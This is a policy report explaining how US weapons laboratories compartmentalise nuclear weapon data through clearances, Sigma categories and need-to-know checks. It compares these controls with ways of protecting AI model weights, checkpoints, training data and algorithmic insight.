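# Need-to-Know Compartments and Two-Person Rules for Nuclear Weapons Data, and Their Use for AI Models

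## What the weapons laboratories protect, and the AI assets compared with it

The United States designs its nuclear weapons at three national laboratories and protects the knowledge held there with several layers of control: a background check on each person, a decision about whether that person needs a particular piece of information, extra restrictions on a few subjects, and, for some operations, a rule that nobody acts alone. Companies that build advanced AI systems have a similar problem. A trained model is a set of files that a thief could copy, and much of the know-how behind it is in the heads of researchers who often talk to each other.

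Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California design the nuclear explosive itself. Los Alamos built the first atomic bombs, and Livermore opened in 1952 as a second design laboratory to compete with it. Sandia National Laboratories, mostly in Albuquerque, engineers the parts around the explosive, such as the arming and firing systems and the locks that keep an unauthorized person from setting a weapon off. All three belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy. Contractors run the laboratories, and their contracts require them to follow the department's security orders.

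The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. Since then the weapons laboratories have relied on simulation, on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and on the records of old tests. So a good part of what they guard is data and computer code, which makes them more like an AI company than one might expect.

### The layers around a weapons document

A classified document carries a level and a category. The level ranks the harm a leak could do. *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018), a manual for the staff who mark documents, gives the test for each level. A leak of Top Secret information could reasonably be expected to do exceptionally grave damage to national security, and a leak of Secret information could reasonably be expected to do serious damage. Confidential is the lowest level, and its test for nuclear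 information is "undue risk to the common defense and security".

The category shows which law makes the information secret. Restricted Data (RD) is information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy. The Atomic Energy Act classifies RD from the moment the information exists. Most other government secrets are called national security information, and they become classified only when an authorized official decides that they should be. If a Livermore physicist works out a new detail of a weapon, that detail is therefore classified immediately, and her laboratory handles it as Secret RD until the Department of Energy rules on it.

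Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) is still classified despite its name, as the Department of Defense points out in *Classification* (2020), a chapter of its nuclear weapons handbook. The energy and defense departments jointly moved this information out of the Restricted Data (RD) category because it mainly concerns the military use of weapons. Examples include yields, deployment locations and the size of the stockpile.

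Nuclear weapon data (NWD) is Restricted Data (RD) and Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) about nuclear weapons, their components and nuclear explosives. It includes all FRD but excludes RD on other subjects, such as generating power from a reactor. The Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (DOE O 452.8A), an order dated 5 August 2026, sets the current rules for NWD.

Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information is a subset of nuclear weapon data. It consists of Secret or Top Secret RD that reveals how a bomb or warhead works or how its components are designed. The Pentagon created the marking to tighten control among its own people. The marking does not cover things that military crews handle, such as arming and firing systems and parts that need regular replacement. According to Sinkula, staff did not have to use the marking within the Department of Energy's complex in 2018.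 The 2026 order requires it on all nuclear weapon data that contains such information.

The layers described so far apply to documents, and the remaining ones apply to people. The first is the clearance, an official finding that a person is eligible to see certain kinds of classified information. The Department of Energy issues two clearances, Q and L. A Q clearance covers every kind of nuclear weapon data in the order's access table, up to Top Secret RD with critical design information. An L clearance covers FRD up to Secret but RD only at the Confidential level.

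A document's classification can lock out people who are cleared to read each of its parts. The document takes the highest level and the highest category found anywhere in it, and RD outranks both FRD and national security information. Sinkula explains that a document with one paragraph of Secret national security information and one of Confidential RD is therefore classified as Secret RD, although no sentence in it is Secret RD. An L-cleared engineer who needs both paragraphs for her work may read either one alone, but not the document that contains both. Classifiers also have to watch for compilations, because a large collection of unclassified facts can become classified if the selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value.

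A clearance alone does not entitle a person to read any particular classified information. The person must also have a need to know, which the Department of Energy defines as a determination that a recipient needs particular classified information to carry out, or help with, "a lawful and authorized government function". Under the Department of Defense's version of the rule, nobody gets access solely because of their office, position or clearance.

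The last set of restrictions covers the Sigma categories, which are numbered subsets of nuclear weapon data with need-to-know protection beyond their classification. Three are active. Sigma 14 covers the vulnerabilities of US weapons to misuse, Sigma 15 covers the design of their use controls, and Sigma 20 covers certain crude improvised bombs. Use controls are the systems and procedures that allow timely authorized use of a weapon and prevent or delay an unauthorized detonation. To read data in any of the three categories, a person must meet all the requirements above and also have an access authorization, a formal approval in that person's name.

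Several layers of restriction can apply to one document. Suppose a Sandia team writes a report on a lock inside one type of warhead. A classifier assigns the report a level, Secret, and a category, RD. The report also gets the critical design marking because one chapter reveals the design of a neighboring nuclear component, and a Sigma 15 marking because another chapter explains how the lock works in enough detail to require it. Four colleagues ask to see the report.

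| Who asks | Clearance | Need to know | Sigma 15 authorization | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician who maintains the team's test equipment | L | Yes | No | Refused, because L does not cover Secret RD |
| Chemist who works on another warhead | Q | No | No | Refused, because her work does not require it |
| Engineer who has just joined the lock project | Q | Yes | Not yet | Refused until the approval comes through |
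| Engineer who has worked on the lock for years | Q | Yes | Yes | Reads the report |

### An impostor, a curious colleague and a thief

The chemist in the table holds the same clearance as the engineer who gets the report, and nobody suspects her of anything. Denying her the report makes sense only if the laboratory worries about its own staff as well as outsiders.

An insider is a person with legitimate access who uses or might use it to do harm. A compartment is a body of information with its own list of approved readers. No one else may read it, whatever their clearance. The Sigma categories work as compartments. Two-person integrity is the principle that no one person should ever have sole control of a sensitive item or action.

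Suppose first that a foreign agent obtains an employee's badge and passwords. The clearance system keeps out agents who apply for a job and fail the background check, but it does much less against this one, because the government investigated the real employee and the impostor is using that employee's clearance. Need-to-know rules and compartments limit the loss to what that employee could reach. A two-person rule also puts a colleague in the room who may notice that the impostor is not the employee.

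Need-to-know rules mostly address a different risk, that cleared people will read things out of mere curiosity. The chemist would probably do no harm with the lock report, but her reading it would not improve the warhead, and she would be one more person who could mention it to the wrong friend or whom a foreign intelligence service could approach at a conference.

A cleared person who steals is harder to stop. If he takes material that his own job requires him to read, he has the clearance, the need to know and the authorization, so he passes every check in the table. Compartments limit how much he can take. Of the controls here, only two-person integrity acts on the theft itself, and it fails if the second person is an accomplice or isn't paying attention.

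### What an AI thief would want

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines, without paying for the training and without the developer watching. Both criminals and governments would want them. RAND, a US research institute, grades the protection of weights from security level 1 (SL1), which guards against amateurs, to SL5, which guards against the most capable states. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) describes controls for the middle of that scale, against organized cybercrime and insiders. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), also from RAND, proposes purpose-built facilities for the top level.

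A checkpoint is a copy of a model that its developers save during training, often with the data needed to resume. A rival developer would want one so that it could continue the training in its own direction. A checkpoint saved before the developers taught the model to refuse dangerous requests would also be useful to someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse them.

Training data is the text, images, measurements and simulation results a model learns from. For an ordinary chatbot, much of it comes from the public internet, and a thief would mainly save the work of selecting and cleaning it. When a weapons laboratory trains a model on test records, however, a foreign weapons program would want the records themselves and might have no interest in the model.

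Laboratories can share a model's weights without sharing its training data. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore recently trained a prototype language model together while each kept its own datasets on site. After each round of training, software exchanged the updated weights and averaged them into a single model. Keeping the datasets separate does not by itself show how much the shared weights reveal about them.

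Algorithmic insight is a technique or a piece of design know-how that improves AI systems. People can share it in code, in a document or in conversation, so there may be no file to guard. It would be most useful to a competitor with plenty of computing power but weaker methods, since one good technique could improve every model the competitor trains afterwards.

Of these assets, algorithmic insight is the most like RD, because both are largely knowledge. Weights are more like a finished weapon because they work for whoever holds them, but a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place.

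Nuclear weapons data and AI models differ more sharply in law. According to Sinkula, outside the Atomic Energy Act the government may classify information only if it owns or controls it, produced it, or had it produced. A model that a company trains with its own money seems to meet none of these conditions, and no statute makes model weights secret from the moment they exist. AI companies therefore mostly decide for themselves who may access their weights, but the government can intervene in other ways. On 12 June 2026 it forced the AI company Anthropic to cut off access to its two most powerful models by imposing an export control on them, as reported in TAG24's *CIA Director John Ratcliffe describes advanced AI as "digital nuclear weapons"*.

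### Why the comparison is now practical

AI models and nuclear weapons data have started to share computers, which is a better reason to compare their controls than how dangerous the models are. Ratcliffe's phrase concerns that danger, as is typical when people in Washington compare AI with the bomb, but readers can learn little from it about badges, file permissions or who may enter a server room.

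On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which begins a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. It directs the Secretary of Energy to build a platform for training scientific foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many tasks) on federal scientific datasets, and for using AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research.

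By the end of the Genesis Mission's first year, the Department of Energy had unveiled the platform, and about 15 federal agencies had joined and committed more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. An associated consortium had grown to around 70 organizations, which is a lot of outsiders for a department that also keeps nuclear weapons designs.

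The Genesis Mission includes weapons work. The department published 26 challenges for it, seven of which focus on nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. The plans include using AI to search the department's archive of old data, including the results of classified experiments and weapons tests.

Commercial models had reached the classified machines before the executive order. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that researchers from all three laboratories share. The model's weights were transported much as a weapon part would be. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), excerpted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, reports that they had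 arrived that May in locked metal briefcases, with an OpenAI representative and an armed escort.

NNSA's leadership also sees a risk in too much separation. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the agency has authorized its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data, partly to support Genesis. Brandon Williams, who heads the agency, compared AI to a river in which industry has the fastest current, and warned that organizations that set up silos will drift toward the backwaters. He was talking about technology projects, but the laboratories' compartments are also silos, built deliberately. The question is which of the laboratories' controls transfer to which AI assets, and how much they would hinder research.

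## The Sigma categories of nuclear weapon data

A Sigma category can make a Secret document harder to get access to than a Top Secret one. For example, a Q-cleared physicist who needs a Top Secret report on how a warhead performs may read it without any Sigma authorization. But if she asks for a Secret report on the same warhead's locks, and that report is in Sigma 15, her colleagues must not share it with her until someone approves her by name.

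The Department of Energy's 2011 order on nuclear weapon data prohibited granting Sigma 14, 15 or 20 authorizations to a whole division or to everyone employed as an engineer. The order also limited the Sigma categories to Secret and Top Secret data. A document lost its Sigma designation if a reviewer removed enough information to lower its classification to Confidential.

### The three active categories

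The Department of Energy's current definition of Sigma 14, the category for weapon vulnerabilities, includes the danger that someone could deliberately use a weapon without authority, which could lead to a nuclear detonation, or stop it from working when the proper authorities want to use it. The manual that governed the category in 1999, the department's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (1999), included only unauthorized detonation.

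Sigma 15 covers the design of use control systems, including their individual features and components. It can also include security verification features that are not formally part of a use control system. The Department of Energy notes that some design information about use control falls outside the category. Roughly, a report on how a lock works would belong in Sigma 15, and a report on how someone might get past it in Sigma 14.

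The Department of Energy created Sigma 14 and Sigma 15 in June 1994 from an older category called Sensitive Use Control Information. It split the material so that it could write stricter rules for vulnerabilities than for designs, according to its 1999 manual. Staff had to track every Sigma 14 document in a formal accountability system and count them all once a year. They did not have to keep such records for Sigma 15 documents, and could store them in the same safe as other classified papers.

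That difference no longer appears in the published rules. The Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026), the order that now governs both categories, applies every requirement to them in the same way. Individual sites may still treat Sigma 14 more strictly under their own policies, but it is hard to tell from the public order alone why the department needs two categories.

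Sigma 20 concerns improvised nuclear devices. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Counterterrorism* (2026) defines an improvised device as one that contains nuclear material, was designed, built or modified by someone outside an official government agency, and can produce a nuclear explosion, or appears or is claimed to be able to. Sigma 20 covers designs and concepts that the department describes as "crude, simple, or innovative", and related ways of manufacturing or processing the parts, but it does not cover every improvised device.

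A stolen warhead that terrorists had altered would count as an improvised device, so a study of tampering with a US weapon could involve both Sigma 14 and Sigma 20 data. The Department of Energy therefore requires its weapons program to coordinate with the counterterrorism side on use control projects with implications for improvised devices.

The Department of Energy publishes less about how it handles Sigma 20 than about the other two categories. According to the catalog entry for the original order, *DOE O 457.1, Nuclear Counterterrorism*, the manual with the procedures was for official use only and was not on the public website. The department also restricted two appendices of the next version, according to *DOE O 457.1A, Nuclear Counterterrorism*. The 2026 order has no detailed public procedure either.

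### Who decides what belongs in a category

Each category covers only part of its subject, so someone has to decide whether borderline documents belong in it. For Sigma 20, the Department of Energy gives the final decision to the director of its Office of Nuclear Threat Science, who also administers the category.

The published 2026 orders name the Use Control Program Coordinator as administrator for Sigma 14 and Sigma 15 but do not name a final adjudicator. In 2011, the Department of Energy made the Assistant Deputy Administrator for Stockpile Management, a senior NNSA official, the final adjudicator for all Sigma questions except those about Sigma 20. The coordinator, as the department's designated expert on use control information, has probably taken over this role for Sigma 14 and Sigma 15.

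Most documents presumably never get that far. Under the 1999 manual, the Department of Energy normally left the laboratory that designed a use control system and a coordinator at the site to identify the sensitive information about that system, so people who understood the hardware made the first decision. A coordinator at each site separately approves who may read Sigma 14 and Sigma 15 data.

### When most subjects had a number

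The Sigma system used to cover far more than it does now. The Department of Energy's *Control of Weapon Data* (1980) sorted nuclear weapon data by subject into eight categories, numbered 1 to 5 and 9 to 11. In September 1986 the department added Sigma 12 and Sigma 13 for nuclear directed-energy weapons, which would convert the energy of a nuclear explosion and direct it at a target.

| Category | Subject |
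|---|---|
| Sigma 1 | How thermonuclear weapons (hydrogen bombs) work, and their complete designs |
| Sigma 2 | How fission weapons work, and their complete designs |
| Sigma 3 | Manufacture and military use of weapons, without a full account of how the nuclear part works |
| Sigma 4 | Preparations for nuclear tests and their results, without the design of the device |
| Sigma 5 | Production rates and stockpile numbers |
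| Sigma 9 | General studies, such as reliability studies, not directly tied to a specific weapon |
| Sigma 10 | Chemistry, metallurgy and processing of materials peculiar to nuclear weapons |
| Sigma 11 | Inertial confinement fusion (fusion by compressing small amounts of fuel) where it reveals weapon data |
| Sigma 12 | How nuclear directed-energy weapons work, and their designs |
| Sigma 13 | Manufacture, use and output of nuclear directed-energy weapons |

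Controls varied among these categories and were strictest for weapon designs. Under the 1980 order, the Department of Energy required a Sigma number on the cover of a weapon data report only if it contained information from Sigmas 1, 2, 3 or 11. If a Secret report with Sigma 1 or Sigma 2 information went missing, its holders had to inform two security and weapons offices in writing immediately, then update them every quarter. The department noted that Sigmas 1 and 2 roughly matched what the Pentagon called Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information.

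A designer and a production engineer could hold the same clearance but have access to different Sigma categories. Under the 1986 amendment, someone who worked on the complete design of a directed-energy weapon needed access to Sigmas 1, 2 and 12. Cleared people who did not need design information would normally get Sigmas 3 and 13.

The Department of Energy's 2011 order lists Sigmas 6, 7, 8, 16, 17 and 19 as not used, but *Sigma Category Definitions*, a list on the Federation of American Scientists' website, defines two of them. It defines Sigma 6 as the design of physical security for weapon facilities and transport, and Sigma 7 as the operations and tactics of protecting them. The wording closely resembles that of the 1999 manual on use control, and the list's sources include documents from 1999 and 2000. Officials may have drafted these two categories around then without putting them into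 force. The list also notes that Sigma 11 has eight subcategories about laser fusion, but omits them because they are Secret Restricted Data.

Sigma 14 and Sigma 15 were narrower than most of the subject categories. Some key officials at the Department of Energy carried badges that gave them unlimited access, but the department still limited them to Sigmas 1 through 13 unless they had prior approval. Without that approval, they could read how a hydrogen bomb works but not about the weaknesses of its locks.

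In 2011 the Department of Energy abolished all ten subject categories and called them obsolete. Most of the information stayed classified, but as ordinary nuclear weapon data with no Sigma number. Some old documents still carry the abolished markings. Under the 2026 order, staff may read an unaltered old document without reviewing or re-marking it, but they must check it for Sigma 14, 15 and 20 information before distributing it.

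### Sigma 18 and the complete designs

The 2011 order also created Sigma 18, a category for information that would let another country or group build a working weapon from a proven American design, with little research and perhaps no nuclear testing. The Department of Energy put complete designs in this category, whether of a whole weapon or of one stage of a thermonuclear weapon. It also included weapon design codes, which are computer programs that simulate how a nuclear explosive behaves and can help a user design a new weapon.

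Information counted as "complete" only if it gave the materials, masses, dimensions, contours and specifications in enough detail for someone to copy the weapon. Seeing a classified display or training model did not count as access to Sigma 18, although the department acknowledged that doing so would be valuable to a country seeking nuclear weapons.

Sigma 18 had no list of authorized readers within the nuclear security enterprise, despite the sensitivity of its contents. The enterprise consists of NNSA's own offices, the three weapons laboratories, the production plants, and the Nevada and Savannah River sites. For staff there, the Department of Energy stated that Sigma 18 was "not a managed program" and presumed that any Q-cleared employee with a need to know was authorized.

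Suppose that in 2012 a Livermore physicist joined a team redesigning part of a warhead. Her Q clearance and her assignment were enough for her to read the complete design, but she needed an individual Sigma 14 authorization to read about the same warhead's vulnerabilities. The department kept formal lists for narrower subjects like this one, while the most complete design data were open to cleared designers who needed them.

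The rules were stricter for people from outside the department. An Air Force officer with a Top Secret clearance, for example, needed formal approval from NNSA headquarters to see Sigma 18 data, had to submit a request at least 15 working days before a visit, and had to renew the authorization at least once a year. The department recorded these authorizations in a central database.

This arrangement let designers do their ordinary work without waiting for permission. But it also meant that headquarters had no list of authorized insiders to check after a leak, as it did for outsiders. Investigators would have had to reconstruct one from computer logs, project records and whatever else the site kept.

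### Documents that became Sigma 18 only together

A complete design is often spread across several documents, so the Department of Energy needed a rule for compilations. Only a compilation that met the Sigma 18 definition had to carry the marking. Once separated, each classified document needed only the protection its own contents required.

An engineer at Los Alamos preparing a safety review might borrow one report with the dimensions of a weapon's parts, another that lists the materials, and a third with the masses and specifications. None of the three is Sigma 18 on its own. If she puts them in one binder, and the binder would let someone copy the weapon, the binder is Sigma 18. That Sigma 18 document no longer exists once she finishes the review and returns the reports to separate shelves.

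The parts of this compilation were already classified, unlike those of the compilations that ordinary classifiers watch for. The collection could keep the same classification level as its parts, but who could read it outside the enterprise changed.

The rule depended heavily on the person who collected the documents. The dimensions report did not need the marking on its own, so the engineer could not have learned from its cover that it formed part of a complete design. She had to recognize for herself that the binder as a whole now needed the marking.

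Computers made this harder, since a few searches can gather what used to take several trips to the archive. The Department of Energy did not require Sigma 18 markings on files inside a site's approved classified network. Staff had to add the marking when they printed the files or sent them outside that network. The rule therefore probably protected information mainly when it left a site, and much less while an employee gathered files inside it. A model trained on many documents makes the problem harder still, because nobody can sort its contents back into separate files.

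### The end of Sigma 18

On 5 August 2026 the Department of Energy abolished Sigma 18. The new order describes what the category contained but gives no reason for ending it.

Several references are out of date. The Department of Defense's 2020 nuclear weapons handbook and FAS both list Sigma 18 as a current category, which was correct under the 2011 order. The only active categories now are Sigmas 14, 15 and 20.

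No public explanation for the abolition of Sigma 18 appears to exist. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), issued the same day, describes a move toward matching security money and staff to the risk to each mission. Dropping a category that nobody managed inside the laboratories would fit that aim, but the aim is a reason for the reform as a whole, not for this particular decision. The department does sometimes explain why it is revising a weapons order. Its *Justification Memo DOE O 452.4B* cites organizations that were trying to insert malicious software or components into the nuclear weapon supply chain. The department seems to have published no such memo for the order that ended Sigma 18.

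One guess is that the Department of Energy dropped the separate category for designs without intending to make them easier to get, because it had raised the protection for all nuclear weapon data enough to make the category unnecessary. In 2011 the department required no more protection for non-Sigma weapon data on its computers than for other Restricted Data. Under the 2026 order, it allows nuclear weapon data only on networks that limit each item to people with the right clearance and a need to know that item. It also requires the critical design marking on all weapon data that qualify.

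The laboratories' own designers will probably notice little change, because they did not need a Sigma 18 authorization before. The change matters more for outsiders. To see Secret design information, a military officer no longer needs a one-year Sigma 18 authorization. Under the new access table, the officer must have a final Top Secret clearance, an introduction to the rules for Restricted Data, a briefing on critical design information, and a need to know. Whether a particular design code counts as critical design information depends on the department's classification guides.

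### Why some subjects get a list of names

The department has not published a general rule for which subjects need a list of approved readers. Judging by its choices, it seems to use such lists for information that few people need for their work and that an adversary could use without much further effort. Information that most designers need apparently stays under the ordinary clearance and need-to-know rules, even if a leak would be extremely harmful.

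The potential for harm cannot by itself explain the pattern. In 1999, the Department of Energy justified strict limits on access to use control information because it could significantly help an adversary obtain an unauthorized nuclear detonation. But a complete weapon design could help a hostile country acquire a nuclear arsenal, which is arguably as great a danger.

The difference is partly due to how many people need each kind of data. Designers need designs to do their jobs, so a list of approved readers would be long and would keep out few people whom the need-to-know rule did not already exclude. Each new designer would also have to wait for an approval that would almost always be granted. By contrast, a physicist can work on a warhead for years without learning the weaknesses of its locks.

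The amount of work a thief would still have to do also matters. A country that steals a complete design still has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium and build factories, whereas knowing a weakness in the locks could help someone use a weapon that already exists. The categories that the department abolished in 2011 broadly fit this reasoning. For example, few people may need exact stockpile numbers, but nobody can use them to build or detonate a weapon.

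Sigma 20 is a useful test of the rule, because the Department of Energy runs it from a different office and for a different purpose. The part of the rule about effort fits fairly well. The department wants to keep this information from terrorists, who usually have far fewer resources than a government, and a crude or simple design would be easier for them to build than an American warhead, though they would still need the nuclear material. The word "innovative" fits less well, since a new idea is not necessarily easy to carry out.

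It is less clear that Sigma 20 data has few readers. The department allows design-related work on improvised devices only at locations that it designates, which suggests a small group. Yet it also makes agreements with other federal agencies for handling Sigma 20 data, so some readers may work far from the laboratories. A formal list could be useful because these readers are scattered and no single employer knows what they all need. Sigma 18 followed the same pattern, presuming access for insiders and requiring individual approval for everyone else. The inferred rule should therefore be that a list makes more sense when readers are few, or when they work outside the community that normally judges their need to know.

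Bureaucracy could well have contributed too when Sigma 18 was abolished in 2026. Sigmas 14 and 15 have their own order and coordinator, and Sigma 20 has its own order and office, but Sigma 18 had only an appendix to the general order on weapon data, so no office may have had much reason to defend it. This does not explain why the department gave insiders such easy access when it created the category in 2011, and that easy access is better evidence for the inferred rule than the abolition is.

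If an AI company followed this rule, it might keep a short list of people who can read about unfixed ways around its models' safeguards. Few employees need that information, and an outsider could use it immediately. The company would not make a similar list for training code that most of its researchers use every day. Model weights are harder to classify because many researchers may need to work with them, as designers do with weapon designs, but a thief with enough computing power could run them without building anything comparable to a plutonium factory.

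## How need-to-know is decided and enforced

The Department of Energy distinguishes a general need to know, which means that a person's duties require a certain kind of information, from a specific need to know, which means that the person requires a particular item. For Sigma 15, the category for use control designs, an official at the person's own site approves access on the basis of the general need. Approval puts the person on the access list but does not entitle them to read every document in the category. Each time they request an item, whoever holds it usually judges whether they have a specific need for it.

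Suppose an engineer at Sandia with a Q clearance has just joined a project on a warhead's locks. She needs a Secret report on an earlier version of the lock, and the only copy she knows of is at Livermore. The report is Restricted Data (RD) with a Sigma 15 marking.

### Approval at Sandia

Sandia National Laboratories makes a rough judgment of an employee's need to know before the employee has a clearance. Its *Request Access for a Member of the Workforce* requires whoever requests cleared access for an employee to give the level and category of the information, how often the employee will use it, and an unclassified description of the duties that require it. This information is enough to support a Q clearance but too general to support access to Sigma data.

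So the engineer applies for a Sigma 15 access authorization under Sandia's local procedures. Sandia's Use Control Site Coordinator decides, and is also responsible for writing and enforcing those procedures. Where a site has no coordinator, the federal Use Control Program Coordinator does the job. In 2010 the Department of Energy required site coordinators to have enough stature in their organizations to implement the rules, presumably because a junior employee would find it hard to refuse a project leader's request.

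According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Requesting Access (Cleared or Uncleared) for a Visitor*, cleared people within the nuclear security enterprise do not need headquarters approval for Sigma access and should arrange it through the relevant program office. Los Alamos had a similar arrangement in 2018, when Sinkula wrote that access to Sigmas 14, 15 and 20 went through a site coordinator.

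This leaves the decision to someone close to the work. A coordinator at Sandia can find out what the lock project involves more easily than an official at headquarters could, but the coordinator also works for the laboratory that wants the project finished.

### The check at Livermore

The engineer is authorized for Sigma 15 as a category, but she still has to explain to the Livermore physicist who keeps the report why she needs it. Under the Department of Energy's 2026 order on use control, he may not send it until he has verified both her authorization and her need for this particular report.

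The Department of Energy also makes the security authority at each contractor-run site responsible for these checks. But its two 2026 orders on weapon data and use control do not explain how to test a claim of need. The physicist might accept the engineer's own account or call her project leader.

He has the same duty if he only tells her what the report says. The department requires people to verify a recipient's access and need before any "communication" of weapon data, which would include a briefing or a call on a secure line.

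Before the report leaves Livermore, the security authority must also verify that Sandia has the right facility clearance and can store the document. Sandia's authorization must appear in the Safeguards and Security Information Management System, a database of facilities approved for classified work.

If the engineer needs only a few pages and they contain no Sigma 15 information, the physicist could have the rest removed. The shortened report must show that it has been redacted, with a record of the change that an auditor could follow. Redacting a report takes more work than sending all of it, so a busy holder may not offer to do it.

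### Keeping the report and getting rid of it

The first page of the report must have "Sigma 15" above its category marking, and a distinctive cover sheet must warn readers that they need an authorization. If an old document lacks the proper markings, staff must add them when they use it.

When the engineer at Sandia goes to lunch, she must lock the report in an approved security container or a vault unless someone with both the authorization and the need to know stays with it or keeps it under control.

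Someone who holds a Sigma document may keep it in a safe with other classified papers if a folder, envelope or divider separates them. However, the Department of Energy allows only people with the relevant Sigma authorization to have access to that safe or its combination. A team that shares one safe may therefore have to buy another. It might be tempted to get authorizations for everyone instead, but that would add people to the authorized list because of where they keep their papers, not because they need the information.

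Staff must destroy extra copies and obsolete documents as soon as practical, subject to federal record-retention schedules. All Top Secret weapon data is accountable, meaning sites track each item in a formal system. The engineer's report is only Secret, and the 2026 orders on weapon data and use control do not require sites to track it this way.

Suppose the physicist mistakenly sends the report a week before the engineer's authorization comes through. Under the Department of Energy's 2010 order, the site coordinator decided whether such a disclosure to a Q-cleared person was serious enough to report. If it wasn't, the coordinator wrote a memorandum and kept it for at least two years if the information was Secret, or seven if it was Top Secret.

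If the coordinator reported it, the site's security office evaluated the case. Officials considering discipline had to weigh, among other things, whether the recipient had a need to know and how careless the sender had been. They could reasonably treat the physicist more leniently than someone who repeatedly sent Sigma 15 reports to people who were merely interested. Violations could also lead to civil penalties under the Atomic Energy Act, and the department's 2026 order on weapon data still lists the regulation on those penalties.

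### Which clearances are enough

Need to know matters only for people whose clearance already covers the information. The Department of Energy's 2026 table compares its own Q and L clearances with the Secret and Top Secret clearances that other agencies use. People with those other clearances also need a "read-in", an introduction to the rules for RD and Formerly Restricted Data (FRD). These are its main rows:

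| Type of weapon data | Q | L | Top Secret, with read-in and critical design briefing | Top Secret, with read-in | Secret, with read-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential RD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret FRD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret RD | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret RD with critical design information | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Top Secret RD | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
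| Top Secret RD with critical design information | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

"Yes" means only that the clearance is high enough.

The 2026 table is stricter than the old one for some military readers and looser for others. In 2011, the Department of Energy let a Pentagon employee with a Secret clearance and a critical design briefing read Secret design information, but that employee now needs a Top Secret clearance. But a Secret-cleared employee, who once needed the critical design briefing to read any Secret RD about weapons, now needs only the general read-in if the document has no critical design information.

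As a result, a Secret-cleared officer who has had the read-in can see Secret RD that an L-cleared employee of the Department of Energy cannot. The department's order gives no reason for this difference, but it makes need-to-know decisions more important, because more people outside the department now have a sufficient clearance for ordinary Secret RD.

### Rules for networks

A physicist at Livermore can refuse to hand a paper report to an engineer who asks for it. If the report is on a shared network, someone must set the permissions before the engineer tries to open it.

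The Department of Energy now allows nuclear weapon data only on networks that enforce the same access conditions as for paper documents, including any Sigma authorization and a need to know the specific information on the screen. A network that checks only whether a user has a Q clearance would not meet this requirement.

The department bars all Sigma data from SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, which the military uses for Secret information. The department does not explain the ban in the order, but it probably does not want to rely on permissions when so many of the network's users work outside its own system of coordinators and access lists.

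The ban on Sigma 14 and Sigma 15 data is old, but the broad test for other networks replaces more detailed rules. In 2010 the Department of Energy prohibited staff from sending Sigma 14 data over any network that NNSA had not explicitly accredited for it. The Enterprise Secure Network, which connects the weapons sites, did not qualify. An accredited network's servers and workstations had to be in vault-type rooms or alarmed repositories that only people with Sigma 14 authorization could enter.

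Secret Sigma 15 data could travel over the Enterprise Secure Network if encryption or another approved method enforced need to know. In 2010, the Livermore physicist could therefore have sent the engineer her report that way, but not a study of the same lock's weaknesses.

The explicit ban on sending complete weapon designs over SIPRNet may have lapsed by accident. In 2011 the Department of Energy prohibited sending Sigma 18 data, which included complete designs and design codes, over that network. It allowed other Secret weapon data outside the Sigma categories to go to the military over SIPRNet without extra encryption, as long as need to know was assured. Complete designs no longer belong to a Sigma category, so the ban doesn't cover them. They may still be kept off SIPRNet because its controls do not meet the general test, but that now depends on someone's assessment of the network.

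The general test can also cover systems that nobody had in mind in 2010, such as NNSA's new cloud for Secret and Restricted Data. The cloud, built in collaboration with Amazon Web Services, supports digital engineering, simulation and data analysis. NNSA's announcement describes design and production agencies using shared tools there "while maintaining boundaries". For need-to-know, it matters a great deal whether those boundaries separate whole sites or individual projects and files.

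### The longer route for visitors

An Air Force engineer who wants to discuss the same lock at Sandia National Laboratories has to go through more people. Her security office completes the Department of Energy's *Request For Visit or Access Approval* (2026), and an authorized Pentagon official certifies that she needs access "in the performance of their duty". Requests for Sigma access go to the department's headquarters. Her host at Sandia must also file a visit request at least five working days ahead. Sandia limits each visit approval to one year.

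In advice attached to the form, Sandia tells visitors to state their purpose clearly, without acronyms, and not to name any Sigma categories. The Department of Energy chooses the categories that the stated purpose requires, and the technical host at the laboratory decides what information to release. This seems better than asking visitors to choose their own categories, because someone who knows the categories works out what access the work justifies.

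A request for continuing visits takes longer, however, and the advice is to allow two to six weeks. Contractors rarely get continuing access to critical design information. A classified meeting may involve another check, because the sponsoring organization usually keeps its own access roster and controls need to know.

The Weapon Data Access Control System, the central database headquarters used for outsiders' Sigma 18 approvals, also covered the other Sigma categories. Under the 2011 order, the Department of Energy's program coordinator entered Sigma authorizations in it for other agencies, members of Congress and their staffs. Under the 2010 order, headquarters also used it to record individuals' access at the weapons sites, and laboratories checked it before sending Sigma 15 documents outside the department.

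The Livermore physicist could check this database to see whether an outsider had a current Sigma 15 authorization. It recorded people's approvals and some of their visits, but not whether she needed his particular report.

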